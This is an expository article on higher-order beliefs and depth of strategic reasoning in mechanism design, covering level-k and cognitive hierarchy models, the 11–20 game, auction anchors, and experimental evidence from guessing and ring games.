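# Depth of reasoning in mechanism design: how many layers of higher-order beliefs people can use

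## What higher-order beliefs are and why a mechanism may require them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as an auction, a voting procedure or a trading rule, that will bring about a desired result. Most other economists take a market or an institution as given and ask what people will do in it. Participants in a mechanism know things the designer does not, such as what an object is worth to them, and will reveal them only if it suits them. Some mechanisms let a participant choose well without guessing about the others. In other mechanisms, a good choice depends on what the other participants want, what they believe, what they believe about other people's beliefs, and so on, and the designer's predictions hold only if people can carry that reasoning far enough.

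The basic vocabulary comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system of communication. Participants send messages, such as bids, votes or rankings, and a rule announced beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize Hurwicz shared that year, compares the mechanism to a machine that compiles and processes the messages it receives, whether true or false.

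### One trade under different rules

Suppose a seller can supply an object at cost C to a buyer who values it at V. The seller knows only C and the buyer knows only V, so each has private information. If they trade at price p, the buyer gains V − p and the seller gains p − C. If they don't trade, both get nothing. A social choice function specifies the outcome the designer wants for each combination of private information, such as a sale whenever V exceeds C. Implementation means choosing a mechanism in which the traders' own behaviour produces those outcomes.

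The simplest candidate is a posted price. The designer names a price, say 50, and the sale goes ahead if both sides agree. The seller should agree if her cost is below 50, and the buyer if his value is above it. Learning more about the other side would not change either decision, so each has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. (When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone, economists call the mechanism strategy-proof.) But a posted price can prevent worthwhile trades. If the cost is 20 and the value is 40, the two could share a gain of 20, but the buyer will refuse to pay 50. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that posted prices, possibly random ones, are the only dominant-strategy mechanisms for this problem in which the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays and nobody loses by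 taking part. A designer who wants the price to depend on C and V therefore has to give up dominant strategies.

In the double auction, which Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983, a trader's best offer depends on beliefs about the other trader. The seller names an ask s and the buyer names a bid b at the same time. They trade if s is no higher than b, at the price αs + (1 − α)b, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) works through the case α = 0.5, where the price is halfway between the ask and the bid. A seller who knew the bid would ask for exactly that amount, provided it covered her cost, because a lower ask would reduce the price and a higher one would prevent the trade. But she doesn't know the bid, so she has to predict it. The bid depends on the buyer's value and on the ask he expects, which in turn depends on what he thinks her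 cost is and what he thinks she believes about his value, and so on with no natural end.

An example shows that higher-order beliefs matter. Suppose the seller's cost is 20 and she is certain that the buyer's value is 80. If she believes he thinks her cost is 70, she can expect him to bid at least 70 if he hopes to trade, since no sensible seller asks for less than her cost. She should then ask for at least 70. If she instead believes he knows her cost is 20, a bid of 30 is quite possible and an ask of 70 may lose the deal. Now add another layer to the first case, and suppose she also believes he thinks she puts his value at only 75. Then he will not expect a seller who hopes to trade to ask for more than 75, and both the ask and the bid should be between 70 and 75.

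Setting α to 1 removes the whole chain. The price is then the seller's ask, so the buyer's bid decides only whether he buys, and bidding his true value is a dominant strategy. The seller maximises (s − C) times the probability that V is at least s. If her cost is 20 and she thinks every value between 0 and 100 equally likely, she should ask for 60. She needs only a belief about the buyer's value and confidence that he will not bid foolishly. Börgers and Li call mechanisms with this property strategically simple.

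### The belief hierarchy and Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of game theory on situations where people do not know each other's payoffs. He set out the regress in steps. The seller's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the buyer's possible values. Her second-order belief is a probability distribution over the first-order beliefs the buyer might hold about her cost. A belief of order k is a distribution over the other side's possible beliefs of order k − 1. The sequence is her belief hierarchy, and beliefs of the second order and above are called higher-order beliefs. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of participants, since each of n players needs n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order ones.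 With ten bidders, each needs 9 first-order and 81 second-order beliefs.

Harsanyi's remedy was to represent the hierarchy with one object, the player's type. A type specifies what the player wants and what the player believes about the other players' types. Those types also include beliefs, so a player's type implies the higher-order beliefs without listing them. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives a small two-player example that fits the trading problem if the players are a seller and a buyer. Each player has two possible types, which specify only beliefs.

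| Type | Belief |
|---|---|
| Seller I | Certain that the value is low and that she faces Buyer I |
| Seller II | Certain that she faces Buyer II; value low with probability 0.3, high with probability 0.7 |
| Buyer I | Even odds between a low-cost Seller II and a high-cost Seller I |
| Buyer II | Certain that the cost is high and that he faces Seller II |

Seller I's first-order belief is that the value is low. She is sure she faces Buyer I, so her second-order belief is that he thinks low and high cost are equally likely. Her third-order belief is that he sees a probability of one half that she thinks a high value is 70 per cent likely. A reader can work out her beliefs at every higher order in the same way from just four lines of text.

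Packing belief hierarchies into types loses nothing essential. Siniscalchi reviews the proofs, by Mertens and Zamir and by Brandenburger and Dekel, that a single universal set of types contains every hierarchy whose layers agree with one another and whose holder is certain that everyone else's layers agree too, certain that everyone else is certain of this, and so on. The common prior, which Harsanyi assumed for most of his paper and much applied work keeps, is a real restriction. It requires everyone's beliefs to derive from one probability distribution over types, which all the players know. The four types above violate it, because Buyer I gives Seller II a probability of one half while Seller II is certain of not facing Buyer I, and no single distribution could produce both beliefs.

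Given types and a common prior, an economist can compute an equilibrium, in which each type's choice is a best response to the others' choices. But this doesn't help the seller in a double auction choose her ask. Li finds the many-level reasoning "fantastical" and doubts that inexperienced traders would find the equilibrium from first principles.

Asking people for the truth directly doesn't remove the need for this reasoning either. Under the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce any equilibrium of any mechanism with a direct one, in which participants report their types and the rule carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. In a direct version of the double auction, the seller would report her cost and the rule would enter her equilibrium ask. Honest reporting is then a best response, on average over the others' possible types, if the others are honest too. Such a rule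 is called Bayesian incentive compatible. But a seller who wants to check that honesty is her best response still has to work through the reasoning behind the rule, including whether the buyer will be honest and whether the prior built into the rule matches her own beliefs. Designers accept this because mechanisms with dominant strategies are so often unavailable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes the shift toward Bayesian mechanisms to negative results such as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which the only dominant-strategy mechanism in quite general settings is dictatorship.

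### Beliefs about rationality

So far the layers have mostly concerned what people want. A separate set concerns how well people choose, and it matters even when everyone's preferences are public. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) illustrates this with a guessing game. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and in one version each earns more the closer their number is to half of the other's. Half of the other number can never exceed 50, so 50 beats every larger guess whatever the opponent does, which rules out 51 to 100. An opponent who has seen this guesses 50 or less, half of which is at most 25, so 26 to 50 are ruled out as well. The third round leaves 1 to 13, the fourth 1 to 7, and after seven rounds only 1 remains. This procedure, called iterated dominance, removes the strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever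 the others do, then repeats with what is left.

Each round requires one more assumption about the players. A player who best-responds to some belief, however odd, is first-order rational. A second-order rational player also believes that the others are first-order rational, a third-order rational player believes that they are second-order rational, and so on. Kneeland (2015) numbers the orders in the same way in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*. Tan and Werlang (1988) proved in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* that a rational player with l layers of belief in other people's rationality chooses a strategy that survives l + 1 rounds of iterated dominance. If rationality is common knowledge (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), players choose only strategies that survive every round. Conversely, Tan and Werlang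 showed that every strategy that survives is compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

That is enough to predict the outcome of the guessing game, but it leaves the outcome of the double auction largely undetermined, even if the traders know each other's preferences perfectly. Suppose both know that the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 80. An ask and a bid at the same price are best responses to each other whether that price is 30, 70 or anything in between. An ask of 100 and a bid of 0 also form an equilibrium, in which the seller keeps the object, because neither trader can bring about a profitable sale by changing only their own offer. Economists therefore distinguish two senses of implementation, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares. Partial implementation requires only that some equilibrium give the outcome the designer wants.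 Full implementation requires the equilibria to yield exactly the wanted outcomes. For these two traders, the double auction achieves partial but not full implementation.

Orders of belief about preferences and orders of rationality are easy to confuse because a belief about someone's beliefs is useful only with some confidence that they act on them. A trader facing the posted price needs no belief about the other side and only first-order rationality. The seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer needs a first-order belief about the buyer's value and must also believe that he is rational, which makes her second-order rational. (Rational here includes never bidding in a way that is sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, a slightly stronger requirement than in Tan and Werlang's theorem.) The double-auction seller who expected a high bid because the buyer overestimated her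 cost used a second-order belief about preferences. She also assumed that he responds sensibly to the ask he expects and trusts her not to ask for less than her cost, which takes third-order rationality. In each of these cases, the order of rationality is one higher than the order of belief about preferences.

### Lining up the counts

The level-k model gives a third way of counting. The model assumes some behaviour for level-0 players, and each higher level-k player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1. The table compares the conventions, using the guessing game as an example.

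| Order of rationality | What it adds | Rounds of iterated dominance survived | Level-k label | Guesses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | Level 0 | 1–100 |
| 1 | Best response to some belief | 1 | Level 1 | 1–50 |
| 2 | Belief that the other is first-order rational | 2 | Level 2 | 1–25 |
| 3 | Belief that the other is second-order rational | 3 | Level 3 | 1–13 |
| Every order | Common knowledge of rationality | All (seven here) | No single level | 1 |

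According to Chen and colleagues, a player shows k-th order rationality exactly when some level-0 behaviour would make the player level k. If we assume a particular level-0 behaviour, the level-k column may not line up with the others. For example, a level-1 player who expects the opponent to guess at random will choose 25, which survives two rounds. A low guess also doesn't prove deep reasoning, since a player who expects the opponent to guess 2 will guess 1 after a single step.

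The terms are also used inconsistently. In *Tight Revenue Bounds with Possibilistic Beliefs and Level-k Rationality*, a study of auction revenue, Chen, Micali and Pass call a player "level-(k+1) rational" if the player is rational and believes that all opponents are level-k rational. This is the order of rationality in the first column of the table, not a level in the level-k model. Their definition contains no level-0 behaviour, and their player believes that opponents are rational to level k or higher, whereas a player in the level-k model believes that opponents are exactly one level below. They number beliefs about the object's value separately, with the same offset as in the trading example. To guarantee a revenue target that depends on k layers of belief about values, their auction needs bidders who are level-(k+1) rational.

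## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Iterated dominance often leaves a wide range of choices open. In the guessing game where the target is half the other player's number, a second-order rational player might choose anything from 1 to 25. Level-k models narrow the range to one prediction by adding an assumption about where a person's reasoning starts. The economists Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced them in the mid-1990s. The models mainly describe how people play a game for the first time, before they can learn from what others did.

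### The level-k recursion

A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all. This player's behaviour is the anchor, a₀, and the researcher has to supply it. After that, the model repeats one operation:

aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here BR(a) is the best response of a player who expects everyone else to choose a. If the anchor is random, a level-1 player best-responds to the distribution of possible choices. Players above level 0 work out their best response correctly and err only in their beliefs about the others. The anchor need not describe any real person. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) remark in *Level-k Auctions* that level 0 exists mainly in the minds of higher-level players.

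The standard illustration is a game in which many people each pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Unlimited rounds of iterated dominance leave only 0. In a level-k model, suppose level-0 players guess at random, so that their average is 50. Level 1 guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level 2 expects everyone to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and level 3 guesses 14.8. The level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which gets closer to 0 with every level but never reaches it.

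These numbers apply to groups large enough that one person's guess hardly moves the average. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess for everyone from level 1 upward.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in this model is sure that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing for someone to believe who has just thought through levels 0 and 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels instead. Their model needs a formula for how common each level is and another for what each level believes:

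f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter τ is the average level in the population. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups at lower levels but overlooks everyone at level k or above. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill, and to the limits of working memory.

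They also cite memory as their reason for choosing the Poisson distribution. A level-k player has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then one more, so the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players should fall as k rises. If that ratio is τ/k, the distribution is Poisson. This restriction barely reduced accuracy in four of the five data sets they examined, where letting the frequency of each level up to 7 vary freely improved the fit (the log-likelihood) by less than 1 per cent.

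With τ = 1.5, the value they suggest for games nobody has studied yet, 22.3 per cent of players are at level 0 and 33.5 per cent at level 1. A level-1 player in the two-thirds game still expects all the others to be at level 0 and guesses 33.3. A level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 (22.3 divided by 55.8) and 60 per cent at level 1. This player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

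| Level | Share of players, τ = 1.5 | Guess, level-k model | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the cognitive hierarchy column are close together and never fall below about 22.3, because even a very high-level player expects many opponents to be at low levels. The level assigned to a guess therefore depends on the model. A guess of 22.2 is exactly what a level-2 player chooses in the level-k model, but it is slightly too low for any player above level 0 in the cognitive hierarchy model.

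Camerer and colleagues prefer the mixture because higher-level players then have more accurate beliefs. In the level-k model, beliefs become less accurate as k rises, which can produce strange predictions. One of their examples is a game in which firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market, and entry is profitable only if the number of entrants does not exceed demand. Suppose level-0 firms toss a coin. Level-1 firms expect half the firms to enter, so they enter if there is room for more than half and otherwise stay out. Level-2 firms expect the others to do that, so they do the opposite, and level-3 firms reverse it again. Averaged over levels, predicted entry jumps once, when demand equals half the firms, whereas in experiments entry rises smoothly with demand.

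Crawford and Iriberri keep the simpler level-k belief. They think it has at least as much experimental support, and it makes auctions far easier to analyse. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) combines the two beliefs in one formula, in which a level-k player gives each lower level h a weight proportional to pᵏ⁻ʰ f(h). At p = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy belief, and as p approaches 0 all the weight moves to level k − 1, as in the level-k model. With τ = 1.5 and p = 0.5, a level-2 player in the two-thirds game guesses 25, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model and 26.7 in the cognitive hierarchy model.

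### The 11–20 money request game

The two-thirds game is awkward for measuring levels because a modest change in beliefs changes the best guess. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game without this problem. Two players each ask for and receive a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

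Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20, the largest sure amount. A level-1 player undercuts that by asking for 19 and expects to collect 39. Level-2 players ask for 18, level-3 players for 17, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, which starts the sequence again.

Several features of the game make it easy to interpret each step down as one level of reasoning. The starting point is obvious, and a different one would often lead to the same choices. If the other player picks at random, every request from 11 to 19 has a one in ten chance of earning the bonus, so 19 is still the best choice. The arithmetic is simple, so mistakes are unlikely. A player doesn't need to be certain of the other's level, since asking for 18 is optimal for anyone who thinks the chance of facing a 19 is above 52.5 per cent. Undercutting takes nothing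 from the other player, so kindness gives no reason to avoid it. Players also have few other rules of thumb to follow, since no request is dominated and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, they randomise over requests from 15 to 20 and ask for 15 or 16 half the time.

Even here, the two models' predictions eventually differ. With τ = 1.5, a level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy model asks for 18, rather than the 17 that the level-k model predicts, because this player considers 19 the most likely request.

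### What the anchor does in an auction

Auctions have no starting point as obvious as 20 shekels. Crawford and Iriberri consider two kinds of level-0 bidder. A random bidder picks any feasible bid with equal probability, and a truthful bidder bids what the object seems to be worth given their own information. The two assumptions can lead to quite different predictions for the same auction.

One of their examples comes from an experiment by Avery and Kagel. Each of two bidders privately sees a signal drawn uniformly between 1 and 4. The object is worth the sum of the two signals to whoever wins it. The auction is second-price, so the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A bidder with signal x knows the other signal is 2.5 on average, which suggests a value of x + 2.5.

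In equilibrium, each bidder with signal x bids 2x. If both follow the same rule, a bidder who only just wins must have the same signal as the other bidder, so the object is worth 2x.

With the random anchor, the opponent's bid carries no information about the opponent's signal, so a level-1 player with signal x learns nothing about the object from winning and bids x + 2.5. With the truthful anchor, the level-1 player expects an opponent with signal y to bid y + 2.5. If she wins, she pays y + 2.5 for an object worth x + y, so her profit is x − 2.5 regardless of y. If her signal is above 2.5, she should try to win every time and bid 6.5, the most a truthful opponent would bid. If it is lower, she should try to lose every time and bid 3.5, the least a truthful opponent would bid.

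| Signal | Equilibrium bid | Level 1, random anchor | Level 1, truthful anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The anchor determines whether a level-1 bidder with a low signal bids too much or too little. It also affects how many steps of reasoning a bid implies. A level-2 bidder who starts from the random anchor expects the opponent to bid x + 2.5, as a truthful level-0 bidder would, and so bids 3.5 or 6.5, the same as a level-1 bidder who starts from the truthful anchor. If someone with a signal of 2 bids 3.5, an observer can't tell whether the bidder took one step from the truthful anchor or two from the random one.

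None of this happens in a second-price auction when bidders know what the object is worth to them. Bidding that value is then a dominant strategy, and everyone from level 1 upward does so with either anchor. The choice of anchor affects behavior only in mechanisms where a player's best action depends on beliefs about others.

### Is the anchor a free parameter?

Because the anchor determines every later prediction, a researcher who can pick a new one for each game can fit almost anything. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, compare the practice to "doing theory with a dummy variable". Crawford and Iriberri answer that the anchor should be as naive as possible, since it represents a player's thoughts before any strategic thinking, and that the best choice is ultimately an empirical question. When they fitted the model to bidding data, they allowed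 both random and truthful anchors. In one set of first-price auctions, they classed 59 per cent of bidders as level 1 with a random anchor and 18 per cent as level 1 with a truthful one. This is a fair way to compare two anchors, but a designer can't learn from it which one to expect in a new mechanism.

A stricter reply is to fix the anchor by a rule before collecting data. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) choose the action that would pay most if the player were certain to get every bonus. In the 11–20 game, that action is 20.

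Yet the level-k model may predict poorly even when the anchor is obvious. Goeree and colleagues put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the other's. With the amounts in ascending order, this is the original game. In their most extreme rearrangement, the row ran from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the far right. Level 0 should still choose 20, but level 1 should now choose 11, the box beside it. Level 2 should choose 12, and only level 9 should choose 19. Many of the 72 students who played this version chose a high number such as 19 anyway.

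The players who chose 19 probably did not reason through nine steps. Asking for 19 gives up only one point compared with 20, and it wins the bonus if the other player chooses 18. The level-k model can treat 19 as a level-1 choice if it assumes that level-0 players choose at random, but critics object to this freedom to change the anchor. Goeree and colleagues instead propose a model of noisy introspection, in which players choose better options more often, but not always the best one, and expect the same imprecision from others. Without the noise, the model reduces to level-k. They estimated it on the original game, and it predicted choices in the rearranged games well. This suggests that the standard model's mistake is to assume that players ignore other people's errors.

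### When several levels choose the same action

Even with the right anchor, different levels may choose the same action. In a bargaining example from Zhang and Sarkar, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get what they claim only if the claims are compatible. If level 0 claims three of five books, level 1 claims the remaining two, and level 2 claims three again, so the claims alone can't distinguish level 2 from level 0. Other researchers had nonetheless used a negotiation game of this kind to measure how deeply language models reason.

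Asking people what they believe can help identify their level of reasoning. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again between cooperating and exploiting each other. Each of the 394 students in the study picked one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting, and in the first and last games also estimated how often others would pick each strategy. A level-1 reasoner may always defect because they expect others to choose among the ten at random, while a level-2 reasoner may do so because they expect everyone else to always defect. Only their stated beliefs distinguish the two. These beliefs also help to identify people who reached the strategy some other way, such as by imitation or confusion.

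### Fitting levels after the fact

Arad and Rubinstein criticize the usual way of estimating levels. A typical study assumes an anchor, lets players make random errors, and then finds the mix of levels that best matches the data. This procedure assigns a level even to people who followed a different rule. In the 11–20 game, every possible request corresponds to some level, so a player who picks 13 by guessing appears to have reasoned seven steps. Arad and Rubinstein also point to an analysis of a hide-and-seek game in which the best-fitting mix included many level-3 and level-4 players. When Stefan Penczynski examined the arguments people gave while playing that game, he found no common starting point and few people who went beyond two steps.

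*Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly, 2022) sets up a tougher test with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. Values and bids are whole numbers, and all values from 0 to some maximum are equally likely. Random and truthful level-0 bidders then have the same distribution of bids, so the level-k predictions don't depend on which type is assumed. With two bidders and a maximum value of 15, raising a bid by 1 increases the chance of beating a level-0 opponent by 1/16. This adds at most 15/16 to the bidder's expected winnings but costs 1, so level 1 always bids 0. Level 2 outbids level 1 by bidding 1, and level 3 bids 2. In equilibrium, by contrast, bidders with high values bid a large fraction of their value.

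Actual bids were far above what levels 1 to 3 predict, and the equilibrium prediction was closer. When Rasooly let the level take any value, the estimates were typically between 30 and 35. Nobody reasons through 30 steps about what an opponent thinks, so the fitted level was just the number that made the formula produce high enough bids. It was also almost unrelated to the level the same person showed in a version of the 11–20 game.

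Defenders of level-k models can point to evidence other than choices. Some researchers have recorded which payoffs people look up before they decide, and others have asked for written explanations. In the original 11–20 experiment, most players who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, but hardly anyone did in Rasooly's auctions. The model may describe thinking that only some games provoke. If so, a designer needs evidence from a setting close to the mechanism in question.

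Committing to predictions in advance is the cleanest protection against fitting a model after the fact. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) generated 883,320 games loosely modelled on the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. The cognitive hierarchy model had no visible advantage over equilibrium in predicting people's choices. Language-model agents, instructed to reason to various depths in proportions that matched the original 11–20 data, predicted better than both. In the average game, they assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The idea of limited reasoning steps seems to have carried over to new games better than the cognitive hierarchy formula did.

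### When an action reveals a level

Zhang and Sarkar state the condition a game must meet before anyone can infer a level from an action. The recursion produces a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the game distinguishes levels up to K if the actions from a₀ to a_K are all different. The bargaining example fails this condition at K = 2. The 11–20 game meets it up to K = 9, but the level-10 action is 20 again. In any game with finitely many actions, the sequence must eventually repeat one, so the game can only measure depth up to some limit. If a player has two equally good responses, the researcher also needs a rule for choosing between them, or the sequence is not well defined.

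Each level of reasoning has a distinct action in the 11–20 game, but a player who has noticed the pattern can keep subtracting 1 without thinking about the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built a version for five players in a ring, who each ask for and receive an amount from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If both neighbours ask for 20, the best response is 17. If both ask for 11, asking for 8 earns 18 in total, but asking for 18 earns 21. The requests from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a player who keeps subtracting 3 gets the wrong answer at level 4.

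The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the rearranged row of boxes that Goeree and colleagues used, each level from 0 to 9 also corresponds to a different amount, and an observer who relied on that alone would conclude that everyone who picked 19 had used nine steps of reasoning.

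## How many steps people and language models take

People playing a new game in a laboratory typically reason one or two steps about the other players, and few go past three. Several different experiments point to that range, although what counts as a step varies among them, and many participants fit none of the rules researchers have tried.

### Guessing games

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each pick a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. The 166 participants were split into three sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3, each lasting four rounds. When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In the first round of the sessions with p below 1, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. The average guess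 in that round was 27.1 with p = 1/2 and 36.7 with p = 2/3.

Many guesses clustered near the predictions of a level-k model that starts from 50, which are 50p for level 1 and 50p² for level 2. For both of the lower values of p, almost half of the first-round guesses were close to one of these two numbers, and few fell between them. Only 6 to 10 per cent of guesses implied three or more steps. Nagel also tried 100 as the starting point, because iterated dominance begins there, but it didn't fit most people's guesses.

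Taking about two steps also worked best. The best guess, given what everyone else did, was about 13.5 with p = 1/2 and about 25 with p = 2/3, both in the range that Nagel counted as two steps. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. A guess near 50p² might therefore come from a person who can't reason further or from one who correctly expects that the others won't.

It might also come from a different kind of reasoning. A person might notice that no sensible player guesses above 100p, have no idea what the others will choose below that, and so expect an average of 50p. This person guesses 50p², as a level-2 player would, after one round of iterated dominance. More generally, k − 1 rounds of dominance followed by a best response to random play in the remaining range gives 50pᵏ, the same guess as a level-k player's.

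Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning. Each player has a target and a range of allowed guesses, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target multiplied by their partner's guess. Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 1.3, while Bob may guess from 300 to 900 and has a target of 0.7. Ann's guess depends on how she thinks about Bob.

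| Ann's rule | What she expects from Bob | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Anything from 300 to 900, so 600 on average | 780 |
| Level 2 | 350, which is 0.7 times the middle of Ann's range | 455 |
| Level 3 | 546, which is 0.7 times Ann's level-1 guess | 710 |
| One round of dominance | Anything from 300 to 630, since 0.7 × 900 = 630, so 465 on average | 605 |
| Equilibrium | 300, Bob's lower limit | 390 |

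Each rule produces its own series of guesses across 16 games with different targets and ranges. The 88 students in the main sessions got a new partner for each game and no feedback. Forty-three of the students matched one rule almost exactly in at least seven games, although they had 200 to 800 whole numbers to choose from each time. Twenty matched level 1, twelve matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. None matched a dominance rule, which is good evidence that the bunches in Nagel's data came from repeated best responses.

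The other 45 students are harder to classify. Most of them rarely made dominated guesses, so they weren't choosing at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had hidden the targets and ranges behind boxes on the screen, and for most students they could use the record of which boxes each one opened, and in what order, as further evidence. They also checked each classification against the other participants' guesses. If another student's guesses predicted a person's choices better than any of the rules did, the assigned rule was probably wrong. After these checks, 29 students remained at level 1, 14 at level 2, ten at equilibrium and only one at level 3, the deepest level found. One more seemed to anticipate what the other participants would actually do. The remaining 33, more than a third of the students, fitted none of these categories and were using some other method or none.

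The ten equilibrium players could have used some algebra to find a pair of guesses that are best responses to each other. This doesn't require a long chain of beliefs, so they may not be very deep reasoners. Some of these games need as many as 52 rounds of iterated dominance, but a player can find the equilibrium without going through the rounds one by one.

### The 11–20 game and an average across games

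People went slightly further in the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein gave to 108 students. Six per cent asked for 20 shekels, 12 per cent for 19, 30 per cent for 18 and 32 per cent for 17. If each shekel below 20 counts as one step of reasoning, about three quarters of the students took one to three steps. In equilibrium, half of them would have asked for 15 or 16, but only 7 per cent did.

The 11–20 game's simple arithmetic and obvious starting point probably explain part of the difference from the guessing games. They also make the game good for measuring depth of reasoning but poor for predicting what people will do in a complicated auction.

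Camerer and colleagues summarised the evidence from many games as an average of 1.5 steps. In their Poisson model, that average puts 19 per cent of players at level 3 or above. The 1.5 average includes people at level 0, so it is lower than the average among those who think about their opponents at all. It also depends on the anchor.

### Ring games

Kneeland measured depth without choosing an anchor. Four players sit in a ring, and each picks one of three actions. Each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a dominant action, which gives the chain of reasoning a definite starting point.

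The ring comes in two versions, which differ only in player 4's payoffs. In the first version player 4's dominant action is a, and in the second it is c. The other three players have exactly the same payoff tables in both. The test is how far around the ring the effect of this change travels:

1. A first-order rational person in position 4 switches from a to c, because the dominant action has changed.
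2. In position 3, nothing about the person's own payoffs has changed. But someone who believes player 4 is rational expects the switch, and responds by moving from a to b.
3. In position 2, a third-order rational person expects player 3 to see this coming, and moves from b to a.
4. In position 1, a fourth-order rational person follows the whole chain and moves from a to c.

Counting switches only works with one further assumption. Someone who is only first-order rational could hold a different, arbitrary belief about player 4 in each version of the game. They might then switch in position 3 by accident and look second-order rational. Kneeland rules this out with an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that people don't react to payoffs too far along the chain for their order of rationality. Someone who doesn't think about player 4's incentives shouldn't change their choice in position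 3 when only those incentives change. Under this restriction, they can believe anything about player 4 as long as the belief stays the same across versions. This is a much weaker assumption than a level-0 anchor, which specifies the belief itself.

Each of the 116 participants played both versions in all four positions. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each of the eight choices, and they learned nothing about the others' choices until the end.

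| Highest order of rationality shown | Participants | Share at this order or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 100% |
| 1 | 27 | 93% |
| 2 | 31 | 71% |
| 3 | 25 | 44% |
| 4 or more | 26 | 22% |

(The shares are the published ones. The individual records put the first-order share at 94 per cent, or 109 people out of 116.)

Kneeland (2015) sets out those records choice by choice in *Supplement to “Identifying Higher-Order Rationality”*, and they show how well the classification fits. Seventy-nine people made all eight choices as their order of rationality predicts. Kneeland assigned another 30 to the nearest order by allowing for mistakes, and the remaining seven to order 0. Nine of the 30 made the same eight choices, switching in positions 4, 3 and 1 but not in position 2, a pattern that no order of rationality predicts. Nine people are unlikely to have made the same slip by chance, so some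 of them were probably following a rule that the classification doesn't include.

The screen layout doesn't seem to explain the results. For 36 of the participants, the payoff tables appeared in a random order, so they couldn't simply read along the chain. In both this group and the rest, 44 per cent reached at least the third order.

Players in the ring game look more sophisticated than those in the guessing games. Almost half showed third-order rationality, whereas Costa-Gomes and Crawford could confirm only one level-3 player among 88. Some of the gap comes from how steps are counted, since an order of rationality allows any belief at the start of the chain and a level in the level-k model allows only one. The ring game also makes the reasoning easier by giving players the four payoff tables, telling them whose action affects whom, and putting a player with an easy decision at the end.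 In a guessing game, players have to discover that there is a chain. For a designer, the ring results are probably closer to what people can do when the steps are shown to them than to what they would do unprompted.

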